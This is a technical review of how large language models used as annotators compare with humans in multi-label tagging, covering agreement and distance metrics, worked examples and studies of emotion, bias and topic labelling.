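# Do Language Models Used as Annotators Apply as Many Labels as Humans, and the Same Ones?

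## Multi-label tagging and how to compare two annotators

In multi-label tagging, an annotator can give each item no labels, one label or several from a list. Suppose a restaurant tags its customer reviews with five labels: food, service, price, noise and location. A review about cold soup and a kind waiter gets two labels, food and service. A review that only praises the soup gets one, and a review that only mentions visiting on a Tuesday gets none. In ordinary classification the annotator picks exactly one category per item, but here the annotator decides yes or no for each of the five labels, and the review gets as many labels as there are yes answers. Two careful people can agree on what a review is mainly about and still disagree on how many labels to give it.

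The labels that one annotator gives to one item form a label set, and the size of the set is its label count. The mean label count is the average over all items. Different distributions can have the same mean, so it helps to look also at the count distribution, which is the share of items that receive 0, 1, 2, 3 or more labels. The prevalence of a label is the share of items that receive it.

Large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in response to written instructions, now do much of this tagging, mainly because they can label more documents than any team of people could. The company Essential AI built *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents labelled in twelve categories, such as subject, page type and reading level. Each document gets one label per category, plus a second if another also fits. A mid-sized model labelled about 100 million documents,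 and the company trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model then tagged the whole collection in about a week on 512 chips. Any tendency the model has to add or omit second labels affects which documents people get when they filter the collection by both labels.

In multi-label tagging, a model over-labels when it gives more labels per item than the human reference, and under-labels when it gives fewer. A similar mismatch appears in both directions in *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for marking the names of people, places and organisations. This task differs from multi-label tagging because each mark belongs to a stretch of text rather than a whole item. *Universal NER v2* gave three models the same guidelines as the human annotators and no further prompting help. On one English dataset, the humans marked 682 names and GPT marked 1,262. On Hebrew and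 Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer names than the humans did.

### The human reference and its combining rule

The human reference consists of the human labels and the rule used to combine several people's answers into one. The choice of rule can determine the result of the comparison.

Three annotators might each give a restaurant review a single label, with one choosing food, another service and the third price. Under a union rule, which keeps every label that anyone chose, the review has three labels. Under a majority rule it has none, because no label got two votes.

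*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) prints the complete label sets that three annotators gave to four sentences from news articles, choosing from a list of 31 types of bias. The average annotator gave 2.33 labels per sentence. The same answers yield 4.25 labels per sentence under the union rule, 2.5 under the majority rule, and 0.25 under a rule that requires unanimity. A model that gave 2.5 labels per sentence would match the majority rule's count exactly, but it would under-label against the union and over-label tenfold against unanimity. Four sentences are too few to support conclusions about bias annotation, as Menzner and Leidner note, but the arithmetic applies generally. Majority voting can also keep more labels than any one annotator gave. For the fourth sentence it keeps six, although the three annotators gave four, five and four, because their sets overlapped in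 pairs and almost every label was chosen by two of them.

Majority voting is still common. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, took the majority of three crowd workers for each post and category, on the usual reasoning that individual mistakes cancel out. It also took the majority of 20 model outputs, so that both sides of the comparison went through a vote. When a researcher compares a single model run with a voted reference, some of the difference in label counts may come from the vote rather than the model. Voting also cannot restore a label that most annotators overlooked, so a correct extra label from a model may count as an error.

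Some researchers prefer not to combine the answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to predict the spread of human judgments. In one of its four datasets, annotators could give a pair of sentences one or more of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. The target for each label is the share of annotators who chose it. If two of four annotators chose entailment and the other two chose neutral, the targets are 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The shares need not add up to one, because an annotator can choose several labels.

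### A hundred reviews and two models

The following invented figures show how the common measures behave on the same data. With 100 reviews and the five restaurant labels, there are 500 cells, and each cell records a yes or no for one label on one review.

| | Human reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with 0 labels | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reviews with 1 label | 80 | 35 | 50 |
| Reviews with 2 labels | 20 | 50 | 20 |
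| Reviews with 3 labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Total labels | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Mean label count | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| True positives (both say yes) | | 110 | 80 |
| False positives (only the model says yes) | | 70 | 40 |
| False negatives (only the reference says yes) | | 10 | 40 |

Cell accuracy is the share of cells on which model and reference agree. Models A and B each make 80 errors in 500 cells, so both score 84%. That is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never assigned any label would score 76% by agreeing with the reference on the 380 empty cells.

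The weakness grows with the length of the label list, since long lists consist mostly of labels that nobody would choose. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it is not a horse, and adding more irrelevant animals to the list raises agreement. In their four news sentences, raw cell-by-cell agreement between annotators is 0.914, but it falls to 0.758 without the 20 labels, out of 31, that no annotator chose.

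Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference. It is 0.61 for Model A (110 of 180) and 0.67 for Model B (80 of 120). Recall is the share of the reference's labels that the model also applied, which is 0.92 for Model A (110 of 120) and 0.67 for Model B (80 of 120). Since precision does not count missing labels and recall does not count surplus ones, F1 combines the two. It is their harmonic mean, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is 0.73 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B.

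So the model that gives 50% more labels than the humans has the better F1. When two models have equal cell accuracy against the same reference, F1 is higher for the one that over-labels more. With the reference fixed at 120 labels and the errors at 80, as they are here, F1 depends only on the number of true positives, which rises by one each time an addition replaces an omission. F1 would be 0.75 if all 80 errors were additions and 0.50 if all were omissions, with cell accuracy at 84% in both cases. A researcher who picks a prompt or a model by F1 may therefore be selecting for over-labelling without noticing.

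These are micro F1 values, calculated from the pooled cells of all labels. Frequent labels therefore dominate, and a model could fail completely on a label like "noise" with little effect on the score. Macro F1 averages the F1 values of the individual labels. It gives a label with three examples the same weight as one with three hundred, so it is unstable when labels are rare. Neither version distinguishes a model that adds labels from one that omits them.

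Exact match is the share of items on which the two label sets are identical. A set with one surplus label scores the same as a set with nothing right. Exact match also tends to fall as sets grow, because there are more decisions to get wrong. In *Auto-Features* (2026), people and a model linked phrases in car adverts to entries on a short list of candidate features. Exact agreement between model and human was 34.1% on records with two or three links and 13.8% on records with four or more, compared with 82.3% and 74.2% on the simpler records that made up most of the data. In the restaurant example, the label counts alone cap exact match at 55% for Model A and 70% for Model B.

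Jaccard overlap is less strict. It divides the number of labels two sets share by the number of distinct labels across both sets, and is usually calculated for each item and then averaged. If the humans chose "food" and the model chose "food" and "service", the overlap is one half. It is also one half if the humans chose both labels and the model chose only "food", so the score doesn't show whether the model applied too many labels or too few. Two empty sets give zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to decide how to score them, which matters when many items rightly have no label.

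### Correcting for chance

Annotators would sometimes agree even if they ignored the text, and more often when labels are very rare or very common. Most corrections for this chance agreement have the form (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Menzner and Leidner estimate expected agreement from how often the annotators used each label overall, which lowers their agreement score from 0.914 to 0.232. With two other reasonable estimates of chance agreement, the same twelve label sets score 0.828 and 0.903. The scores differ only because chance agreement is defined differently, and Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the correction before looking at the results.

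Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance using disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Observed disagreement is the average distance between two annotators' answers to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than random pairing gives about 0. Alpha works with missing answers and any number of annotators, and the researcher can choose any distance measure, including one between sets of labels.

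The usual choice for sets is MASI. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) set it out for annotators who may give several answers. MASI multiplies Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus the product. Food against food plus service scores 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Food plus price against food plus service scores 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Adding or omitting a label therefore lowers the score less than swapping one for another, which often fits what people mean by agreement. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used alpha with MASI for speech recordings. Listeners could attach several emotions to each recording, and the number of listeners varied between recordings.

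Like Jaccard, alpha with MASI cannot show whether a model applies more or fewer labels than humans. It is symmetrical, so a low value may come from a model that adds labels, drops them or confuses them. No fixed level of alpha counts as good. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) found that the threshold for acceptable agreement varies greatly with the task and the distance measure, and Passonneau holds that it depends on what the labels are for.

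Chance correction can take label counts into account directly, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* shows why it sometimes must. There, two annotators agree in a category if they share at least one label. With five equally likely labels, two people who each pick one at random agree 20% of the time. If one of them picks two, the figure is 40%, and if both do, it is 70%. A model could raise its agreement simply by always giving a second label. Essential AI therefore computed expected agreement from each annotator's own record of giving no, one or two labels, which removes the advantage on average. (The "gold" annotators in that comparison were themselves models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the resulting 0.74 for the labelling model measures agreement between machines.)

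### The count gap

None of the scores so far shows whether an annotator applies too many or too few labels, but we can derive this in three lines from two entries in the table.

The model's total number of labels is TP + FP.
The reference's total number of labels is TP + FN.
The difference is FP − FN, and dividing by the number of items gives:

mean count gap = (false positives − false negatives) / items

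The count gap for Model A is (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.6 labels too many per review, and for Model B it is (40 − 40) / 100 = 0. Cell accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the count gap depends on their difference, so neither determines the other. Both models make 80 errors, but Model A applies 60 more labels than Model B across the hundred reviews. Readers can calculate the count gap for any study that publishes true positives, false positives and false negatives, even if the study doesn't report it.

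The identity holds for each label separately. A label's prevalence gap is the model's prevalence minus the reference's, which equals the label's false positives minus its false negatives, divided by the number of items. The prevalence gaps of all five labels add up to the mean count gap. Gaps with opposite signs cancel in that sum, so a model that applies the food label to ten too many reviews and the noise label to ten too few can match the reference's mean label count while getting the prevalence of both labels wrong. A prevalence gap can also hide errors within a single label. If a model applies the noise label to ten reviews that shouldn't have it and misses ten that should, its prevalence gap for noise is zero.

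### Distances between distributions

Model B assigns the same mean number of labels per review as the humans, but the distribution of its label counts differs. It gives no labels to 20 reviews and three labels to ten, while the humans gave every review one or two. Detecting this difference requires a distance between the full distributions of label counts.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.45 between the humans' count distribution and Model A's, and 0.30 between the humans' and Model B's.

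Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions, p and q, with their average, m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from m is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all outcomes, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of that quantity for p and for q. With base-2 logarithms, it also ranges from 0 to 1. The values for Model A and Model B are nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.18.

Both measures treat the possible counts as unordered categories, so a review that moves from one label to two counts the same as a review that moves from one to five. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams, defines it as the minimum cost of transforming one distribution into the other. For label counts, the cost is the number of labels added or removed, averaged over the reviews. Turning Model A's counts into the humans' means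 removing one label from each of the 15 reviews that have three, then one from 45 of the 65 reviews that now have two. That makes 60 steps for 100 reviews, a distance of 0.60. Model B needs one label added to each of the 20 empty reviews, one removed from each of the ten with three, and one removed from ten of those with two. That makes 20 steps up and 20 down, a distance of 0.40. The Wasserstein distance adds these upward and downward steps together, whereas they cancel out in the mean. The distance is never smaller than the size of the mean count gap, and it equals that size when all the steps go the same way, as they do for Model A.

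| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Micro F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Mean count gap | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Total variation of counts | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of counts | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Wasserstein distance of counts | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A distance between count distributions does not show which labels the model gave or which reviews it gave them to. If the humans' label sets were shuffled at random among the hundred reviews and compared with the originals, all three distances would be zero. These distances can therefore supplement F1 or alpha but not replace them.

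When applied to labels instead of counts, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence can miss a difference in how many labels two annotators apply. Both need shares that add up to one, and prevalences in multi-label data usually do not, so a researcher may convert them into each label's share of all labels given. That conversion removes the label count. If Model A used every label one and a half times as often as the humans, its mix of labels would be identical to theirs and the distance would be zero. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe avoids this problem on its multi-label dataset by computing the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, for each label's yes and no shares and then averaging over labels, so a surplus label always increases the distance. It uses Wasserstein distance only for the datasets with ordered rating scales.

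### How far apart two people are

A distance of 0.49 is hard to judge on its own, because it might reflect poor agreement or be as close as two human annotators come to each other.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) compares how the votes of humans and of three models are distributed over the labels for each passage. Trained student assistants labelled 2,184 passages from debates between 1867 and 2025 as expressing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. They divided the first two into four subtypes each, which makes ten fine-grained labels. Each annotator gave each passage only one label, so the distances between the human and model distributions can't show whether models apply as many labels as humans.

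On the ten fine-grained labels, the average total variation distance between the three-model ensemble and the humans was 0.49. For comparison, Kostikova and colleagues randomly split the human annotators into two groups ten times and found an average distance of 0.45 between the groups. They also shuffled the model predictions among the passages, which kept the overall mix of labels but removed any connection with the text, and the distance rose to 0.75. The ensemble is therefore almost nine tenths of the way from shuffled labels to human agreement. With only the four broad categories, the distances are 0.32 for the ensemble, 0.19 between humans and 0.59 for the shuffled labels, which puts the ensemble about two thirds of the way. The models thus come closer to human agreement on the fine-grained labels, where humans agree less with each other.

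The human baseline probably makes the models look somewhat better than it should, because splitting the annotators leaves fewer people on each side, and small groups differ more by chance. The distance measure, however, works against individual models. Their distances of 0.57 to 0.59 on the fine-grained labels are partly due to each model putting all its weight on one label. If a panel splits two to one, even the best single label is at a distance of one third from the panel.

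A model can agree with human annotators about as well as they agree with each other and still get the label totals wrong. On the main fine-grained test, GPT-5 had a macro F1 of 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 of a human compared with the other humans, yet its decade-by-decade trends for the labels had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the human trends. The errors were systematic. For example, the open model gpt-oss-120B labelled as group-based solidarity 32% of the passages that humans had labelled as compassionate solidarity. GPT-5 recognised only 27% of the cases in the mixed category, which is the closest equivalent in this scheme to giving two labels at once, while human annotators recognised 42%. The models tended to assign the rest to one side, though Llama-3.3-70B was an exception and recognised 47%. A statistical correction based on a small human-coded sample raised the correlation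 between the ensemble's fine-grained trends and the human ones from 0.54 to 0.76.

When annotators can choose several labels, the human baseline must also include how many labels each person chooses. *Auto-Features* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.682 between its model and a human annotator and 0.641 between two humans. The human figure is based on 108 tasks that two people had both done, while the model annotated all 1,301 records, and the study claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator. In about a quarter of the human pairs (30 of 118), the two people chose overlapping links but one linked more than the other, a pattern that looks like over-labelling when one of the two annotators is a model.

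Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human baseline to decide whether a model may replace human annotators. They object that accuracy and F1 against a majority vote discard the views of individual annotators, and that nobody can say whether an F1 of 0.6 is enough. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and scores both that person and the model on each item by how well each agrees with the remaining annotators. It then computes the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model wins against that person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple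 testing, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed.

The allowance means that a model may pass while being slightly worse than a person. More important for tagging, the result depends on the score used. If the score is Jaccard overlap, a model that often adds a plausible label may pass, because the overlap is symmetric and doesn't show which annotator applied more labels. Calderon and colleagues also provide a version of the test for numerical answers. Running this version on the label counts alone, as a second test, would check whether the model's count is as close to the other annotators' counts as one more person's would be.

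## Emotions in Reddit comments: which labels models overuse

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides about 58,000 short English Reddit comments with human labels for 27 emotions plus neutral. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined when no two of them agreed on a label. Raters could choose several emotions, but they were told to choose only those they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, and to choose neutral if they were not certain of any.

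Of the comments, 83% have one label, 15% have two and about 2% have more, for a mean of roughly 1.2. These percentages fit the training set, which keeps a label only if at least two raters chose it. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) reports that 36,308 of the 43,410 comments in that set (84%) have exactly one label. The percentages cannot describe the union of all raters' labels, because a union contains a single label only if every rater chose only that label, and three or more raters agreed on any label for just 31% of comments. The mean of 1.2 is therefore only a rough guide to how many labels a single rater gives.

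*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the GoEmotions raters with four small or cheap zero-shot models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The sample had 2,000 comments: 500 on which all raters chose the same emotion, 1,000 with partial agreement, and 500 on which no two raters shared a label. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is) from 0 to 1. A parallel experiment on a second dataset, EmoBank, brought the total to 640,000 responses.

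The prompt listed the 28 label names without definitions and asked for all that apply, or neutral if the text expressed no specific emotion. The human raters were given definitions and example texts, and were asked to be reasonably confident in their labels. A rater who half suspected annoyance would choose neutral, while a model following its prompt could reasonably answer annoyance. Some of the models' extra labels may therefore come from the difference in instructions, but Inoshita and colleagues did not try another prompt.

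### Disapproval, amusement and neutral

Inoshita and colleagues published a prevalence gap for each label, based on the average share of raters and the average share of model responses that chose it. The last three rows below are sums of these gaps.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +0.182 | +0.156 | +0.270 | +0.020 |
| Amusement | +0.097 | +0.153 | +0.090 | +0.021 |
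| Anger | +0.072 | +0.044 | +0.132 | +0.019 |
| Neutral | −0.122 | −0.038 | −0.143 | +0.161 |
| 11 negative emotions | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.68 | +0.06 |
| All 27 emotions | +0.69 | +0.79 | +1.14 | −0.04 |
| All 28 labels | +0.57 | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.12 |

GPT, Claude and Llama overuse disapproval more than any other label, with 16 to 27 extra uses per hundred comments. Inoshita and colleagues describe these three models as biased towards negative emotions. This description fits Claude less well, because negative emotions make up half of its net surplus of emotion labels, compared with about 60% for GPT and Llama. Claude overuses amusement almost as much as disapproval.

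Neutral works in this dataset much like an empty label set, so a model that finds more emotions should use it less. GPT and Llama do use it less than the raters, but Claude uses it only slightly less. (The study's main text gives values between −0.12 and −0.14 for all three models, but the full table lists −0.038 for Claude.) Qwen labels far more comments neutral than the raters do, despite having the same prompt as the other models, so the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

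Qwen also has the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distributions, at 0.453, compared with 0.558 for GPT, 0.584 for Llama and 0.587 for Claude. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to caution, since a model that often answers "neutral" avoids large errors. The results are similar on EmoBank, where raters scored sentences from 1 to 5 on how pleasant, excited and in control they sound instead of choosing labels. Qwen had the smallest average error there but the weakest correlations with the human scores, because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

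The sample has a much larger share of comments with full agreement or no agreement than GoEmotions as a whole, where the shares are 13.6% and 6.3%. Weighting the three groups by their shares in GoEmotions barely changes the divergence, which moves from 0.558 to 0.555 for GPT and from 0.453 to 0.452 for Qwen. The prevalence gaps have no published breakdown by group, so they can't be reweighted this way and describe this sample, not Reddit comments in general.

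### What rescaling removes

Before computing the divergence, Inoshita and colleagues took the fraction of raters who chose each label and rescaled these fractions to sum to one. As with prevalences, this removes information about how many labels the raters applied. Suppose ten people label two comments. All ten choose both joy and surprise for the first, while five choose only joy and five choose only surprise for the second. After rescaling, both comments have a value of one half for each label, even though the first received twice as many labels.

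| | Comment A: everyone chose both | Comment B: half chose each |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing joy | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share choosing surprise | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean label count | 2 | 1 |
| Shares after rescaling | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

After rescaling, the two comments are identical, so the divergence between them is zero. A model that answered "joy, surprise" all 40 times would match comment B perfectly, even though it gave twice as many labels as the people did.

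This is because the unscaled shares for a comment add up to the mean number of labels per annotator, and rescaling divides by that mean.

Surplus labels can still raise the divergence, but a high divergence doesn't show that a model gave too many labels. If every rater chose only joy, a model that always answers "joy, surprise" has a divergence of 0.31. A model that gives one label each time, joy half the time and surprise the other half, has the same divergence. On the 500 comments with full agreement, GPT averaged 0.448. It would score about the same if it added two wrong labels to the right one on every comment, or if it were perfect on 55% of comments and completely wrong on the rest.

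The study's measure of uncertainty, entropy, has the same problem. Entropy is higher when votes are spread more evenly over more labels. Inoshita and colleagues found only weak correlations between human and model entropy (0.20 to 0.24 for the zero-shot models). But comments A and B both have an entropy of one bit, although everyone agreed about A and the raters of B were split evenly. Some of what the study treats as human uncertainty may be agreement that a comment expresses two emotions.

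*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) avoids the problem by treating each label's vote share as a separate yes-or-no probability. Three annotators labelled sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. For a sentence in which the old man thanks someone for being kind, all three chose trust, two chose joy, and one added sadness and surprise. The shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to an average of 2.33 labels per annotator. Rescaling the shares to add up to one would cut trust to 0.43, although all three annotators chose it. But the method leaves out annotators who gave a sentence no emotion, so the shares can never add up to less than one.

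The prevalence gaps can be used to estimate how many labels each model applied per comment, which the divergence doesn't show. If the human shares and the model shares each summed to one, the 28 gaps for each model would sum to zero, apart from rounding. They sum to +0.57 for GPT, +0.76 for Claude, +1.00 for Llama and +0.12 for Qwen. Inoshita and colleagues mention rescaling only the human shares, so the model shares in the table are presumably unscaled. In that case, the human shares add up to exactly one label per comment, and the models applied on average about 1.57 (GPT), 1.76 (Claude), 2.00 (Llama) and 1.12 (Qwen).

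The raters gave somewhat more than one label each. If their mean was 1.2, the true gaps in label count are about +0.37 for GPT, +0.56 for Claude, +0.80 for Llama and −0.08 for Qwen. GPT, Claude and Llama over-label on any plausible human mean, but Qwen might be slightly over or slightly under. Rescaling the human labels can't explain the disapproval result either, because it would have removed only about 0.2 labels per comment, spread over 28 labels, and the disapproval gap alone is 0.16 to 0.27.

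### Emotions with and without word cues

To check whether the models gave each emotion to the right comments, Inoshita and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the emotion's human and model shares across comments. The correlation was highest for gratitude (0.63 to 0.76) and love (0.51 to 0.66), and very low for approval (0.10 to 0.15), realization (0.06 to 0.18) and nervousness (0.06 to 0.13). Their explanation is that grateful people usually write "thanks", while annotators have to infer approval and realization from context.

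They tested this with a "lexical transparency" score, which averages two components. The first is the similarity between an emotion's name and the comments labeled with it, measured with embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). The second is the share of those comments that contain a word listed for that emotion in a standard emotion dictionary. Across the 28 categories, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human–model agreement. The dictionary component, which tests for explicit words more directly, had a correlation of only 0.28, which was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports a link between agreement and how closely comments resemble the name of their emotion, but it is weaker for literal word matching.

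Humans find the same emotions hard. Demszky and colleagues found that raters agreed most on emotions with strongly associated words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement, and tended to agree less on emotions with few such words, such as grief and nervousness. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, a 2025 comparison, reports the same pattern among both human annotators and models, with approval, relief and realization among the harder emotions. A model can't correlate strongly with raters whose ratings don't correlate with each other, so without a human baseline for each emotion, it's unclear how much of the low score for realization is due to the model.

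Word cues also don't predict overuse well. Disapproval and realization are both among the five categories with the least clear word cues. Models heavily overuse disapproval, but the gaps between models and humans are small for realization. Amusement has some of the clearest cues, yet three models overuse it.

Removing the cues can change which labels a model overuses. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 sentences without explicit emotion words, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 95.9% on relief and a precision of 42.2%. These two figures are enough to compare label totals. The model's total is TP / precision and the reference's total is TP / recall, so:

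model total / reference total = recall / precision

GPT-5.5 applied the relief label about 2.3 times as often as it appears in the human reference. GPT-5.4-mini barely overused it on the Reddit comments (+0.005), though the models and prompts also differ.

### Fine-tuning and calibration

The fifth model was RoBERTa-base, a much smaller and older language model fine-tuned on the GoEmotions training set. Its divergence from the human distributions was 0.299, about half that of most of the zero-shot models, and its entropy correlation was 0.47. On comments on which all annotators agreed, its divergence was 0.10.

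A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model the labelling conventions of a particular dataset. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) merged the positive GoEmotions categories into a single joy class, and a zero-shot system labelled 306 of the 2,034 joy comments as anger. The study suggests that a fine-tuned model can learn what joy means in this dataset, while a zero-shot model has to rely on the everyday meaning. However, on another emotion dataset, with only 1,388 training texts, the fine-tuned model did worse.

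RoBERTa's lead may also be partly inflated. Inoshita and colleagues do not report excluding its training comments from their sample. Four fifths of the comments with an agreed label went into the training set, so if they ignored that split when sampling, RoBERTa had already been trained on roughly 400 of the 500 full-agreement comments and their labels. The training set excludes comments without any shared label, so the 500 of those in the sample were new to RoBERTa.

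The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning fixes the label count. Inoshita and colleagues used RoBERTa's output as probabilities that sum to one, which don't show how many labels apply. Converting them into label sets requires a threshold above which a label applies, and a low threshold produces many labels. Demszky and colleagues' original fine-tuned model, based on RoBERTa's predecessor BERT, had higher recall than precision on 25 of the 28 labels, which means it applied those labels more often than they appear in the reference. It used disapproval about 2.1 times as often (recall of 0.61 / precision of 0.29) and neutral 1.5 times as often.

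Inoshita and colleagues also tried three calibration methods to correct the zero-shot models' output. They split the 2,000 comments into five parts, learned each correction on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every part had been used for testing.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T, that makes all the model's distributions flatter or sharper. This T is separate from the temperature used to generate answers. The method raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. The order of the labels never changes, so temperature scaling can't help with a label that the model ranks too high.

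Bias correction adjusts each label separately. It measures the label's prevalence gap on the training comments, subtracts that gap from the model's share on every new comment, and rescales. With a gap of 0.18 for disapproval, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.42 before rescaling. The method subtracts the same 0.18 whether the model's share for disapproval is near 0 or near 1.

Isotonic regression replaces that fixed subtraction with a curve for each label. The curve is the closest fit to the human shares that never goes down as the model's share rises. If human shares for disapproval averaged 0.3 on comments where the model's share was near 1, the curve maps 1 to 0.3 and can leave shares near zero almost unchanged.

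| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT and Claude and by 14% for Llama. For these models, it reduced the divergence on 62–64% of comments. Isotonic regression and bias correction both made Qwen worse, and temperature scaling improved it by less than 1%. The lowest divergence after calibration was 0.449, which is 50% higher than RoBERTa's 0.299.

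Because the human targets sum to one, this method doesn't teach a model how many labels to give. It could if researchers fitted it to the unscaled shares and skipped the final rescaling. Isotonic regression preserves averages on its training data, so each label's average share there would match its human prevalence, and these averages would sum to the mean human label count. Individual comments could still get the wrong labels.

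### Emotion studies without a surplus

Precision and recall from other studies show that models do not always over-label emotions. In *What About Emotions?*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,112 sentences from app reviews with emotions from a set of eight, plus neutral and a reject label for unreadable text. Their guidelines allowed more than one emotion only when different parts of a sentence expressed them, and the final labels averaged 1.14 per sentence. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same ten pages of guidelines as the human annotators. The ratio of recall to precision was 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.97 for Mistral and 1.00 for Gemini, so all three gave about as many labels as the human reference, or slightly fewer.

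When Motger and colleagues combined the three models by majority vote, the result had about 5% fewer labels than the reference. It still had too many anger labels (48, against the humans' 27) and too few for surprise (29 against 54) and trust (about 110 against 151). Detailed guidelines may have kept the total down, but the study didn't test the models without them.

In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), whether a model gave more or fewer emotion labels than the reference depended on the model. If the published precision and recall pool all labels, Gemma 3 27B gave about 5% more, a Mistral model adapted for psychology gave 60% more, and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B gave 60% fewer.

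Training can also deliberately reduce the number of labels a model gives. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) describes a model that names emotions in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Its developers penalised long answers because they worried the model would learn to list many emotions just to raise its recall. The model mostly gives two emotion words per sample, while the human reference typically has five to eight. They present the low count as evidence that the penalty works, but it is severe under-labelling compared with the human reference.

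A model that applied the right number of labels could still choose the wrong ones. Iyer and colleagues asked six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, for just one emotion on the GoEmotions comments that have exactly one label. The models chose the right emotion from the full list only 21–27% of the time. Because the number of labels was fixed in advance, nearly all of the error was in the choice of emotion.

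Human annotators also differ in how many labels they apply. In the Hemingway study by Ohman and Koufakou, the two more active annotators gave 1.96 and 1.87 labels per sentence, while the third gave 0.12. Ohman and Koufakou attribute the third annotator's low count to low engagement and treat the blanks as missing answers. If they had counted the blanks as judgments that no emotion was present, the average human label count would have fallen by almost a third, and a model giving 1.9 labels per sentence would have exceeded the human average by nearly half instead of matching it.

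## Software issues and biomedical concepts: tagging from long or open lists

The 28 GoEmotions labels fit easily into a prompt, but other tagging tasks use lists of thousands of labels or no list at all. A closed list limits annotators to the labels on it, while open tagging lets them make up their own. "Too many labels" in open tagging can mean too many on each item or too many distinct labels across the whole collection, and either can happen without the other.

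In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (Wang, Lin and Koedinger, 2025), GPT-4o-mini named the skill behind each of 646 multiple-choice questions from a course on e-learning. It gave each question exactly one label but produced 569 distinct labels overall, compared with 101 in a scheme written by teachers. Two questions about random assignment got separate skills because one label had the extra words "in experimental design". Merging labels with very similar meanings reduced the total to 428 and slightly improved predictions of students' answers, but the teachers' scheme still predicted them better.

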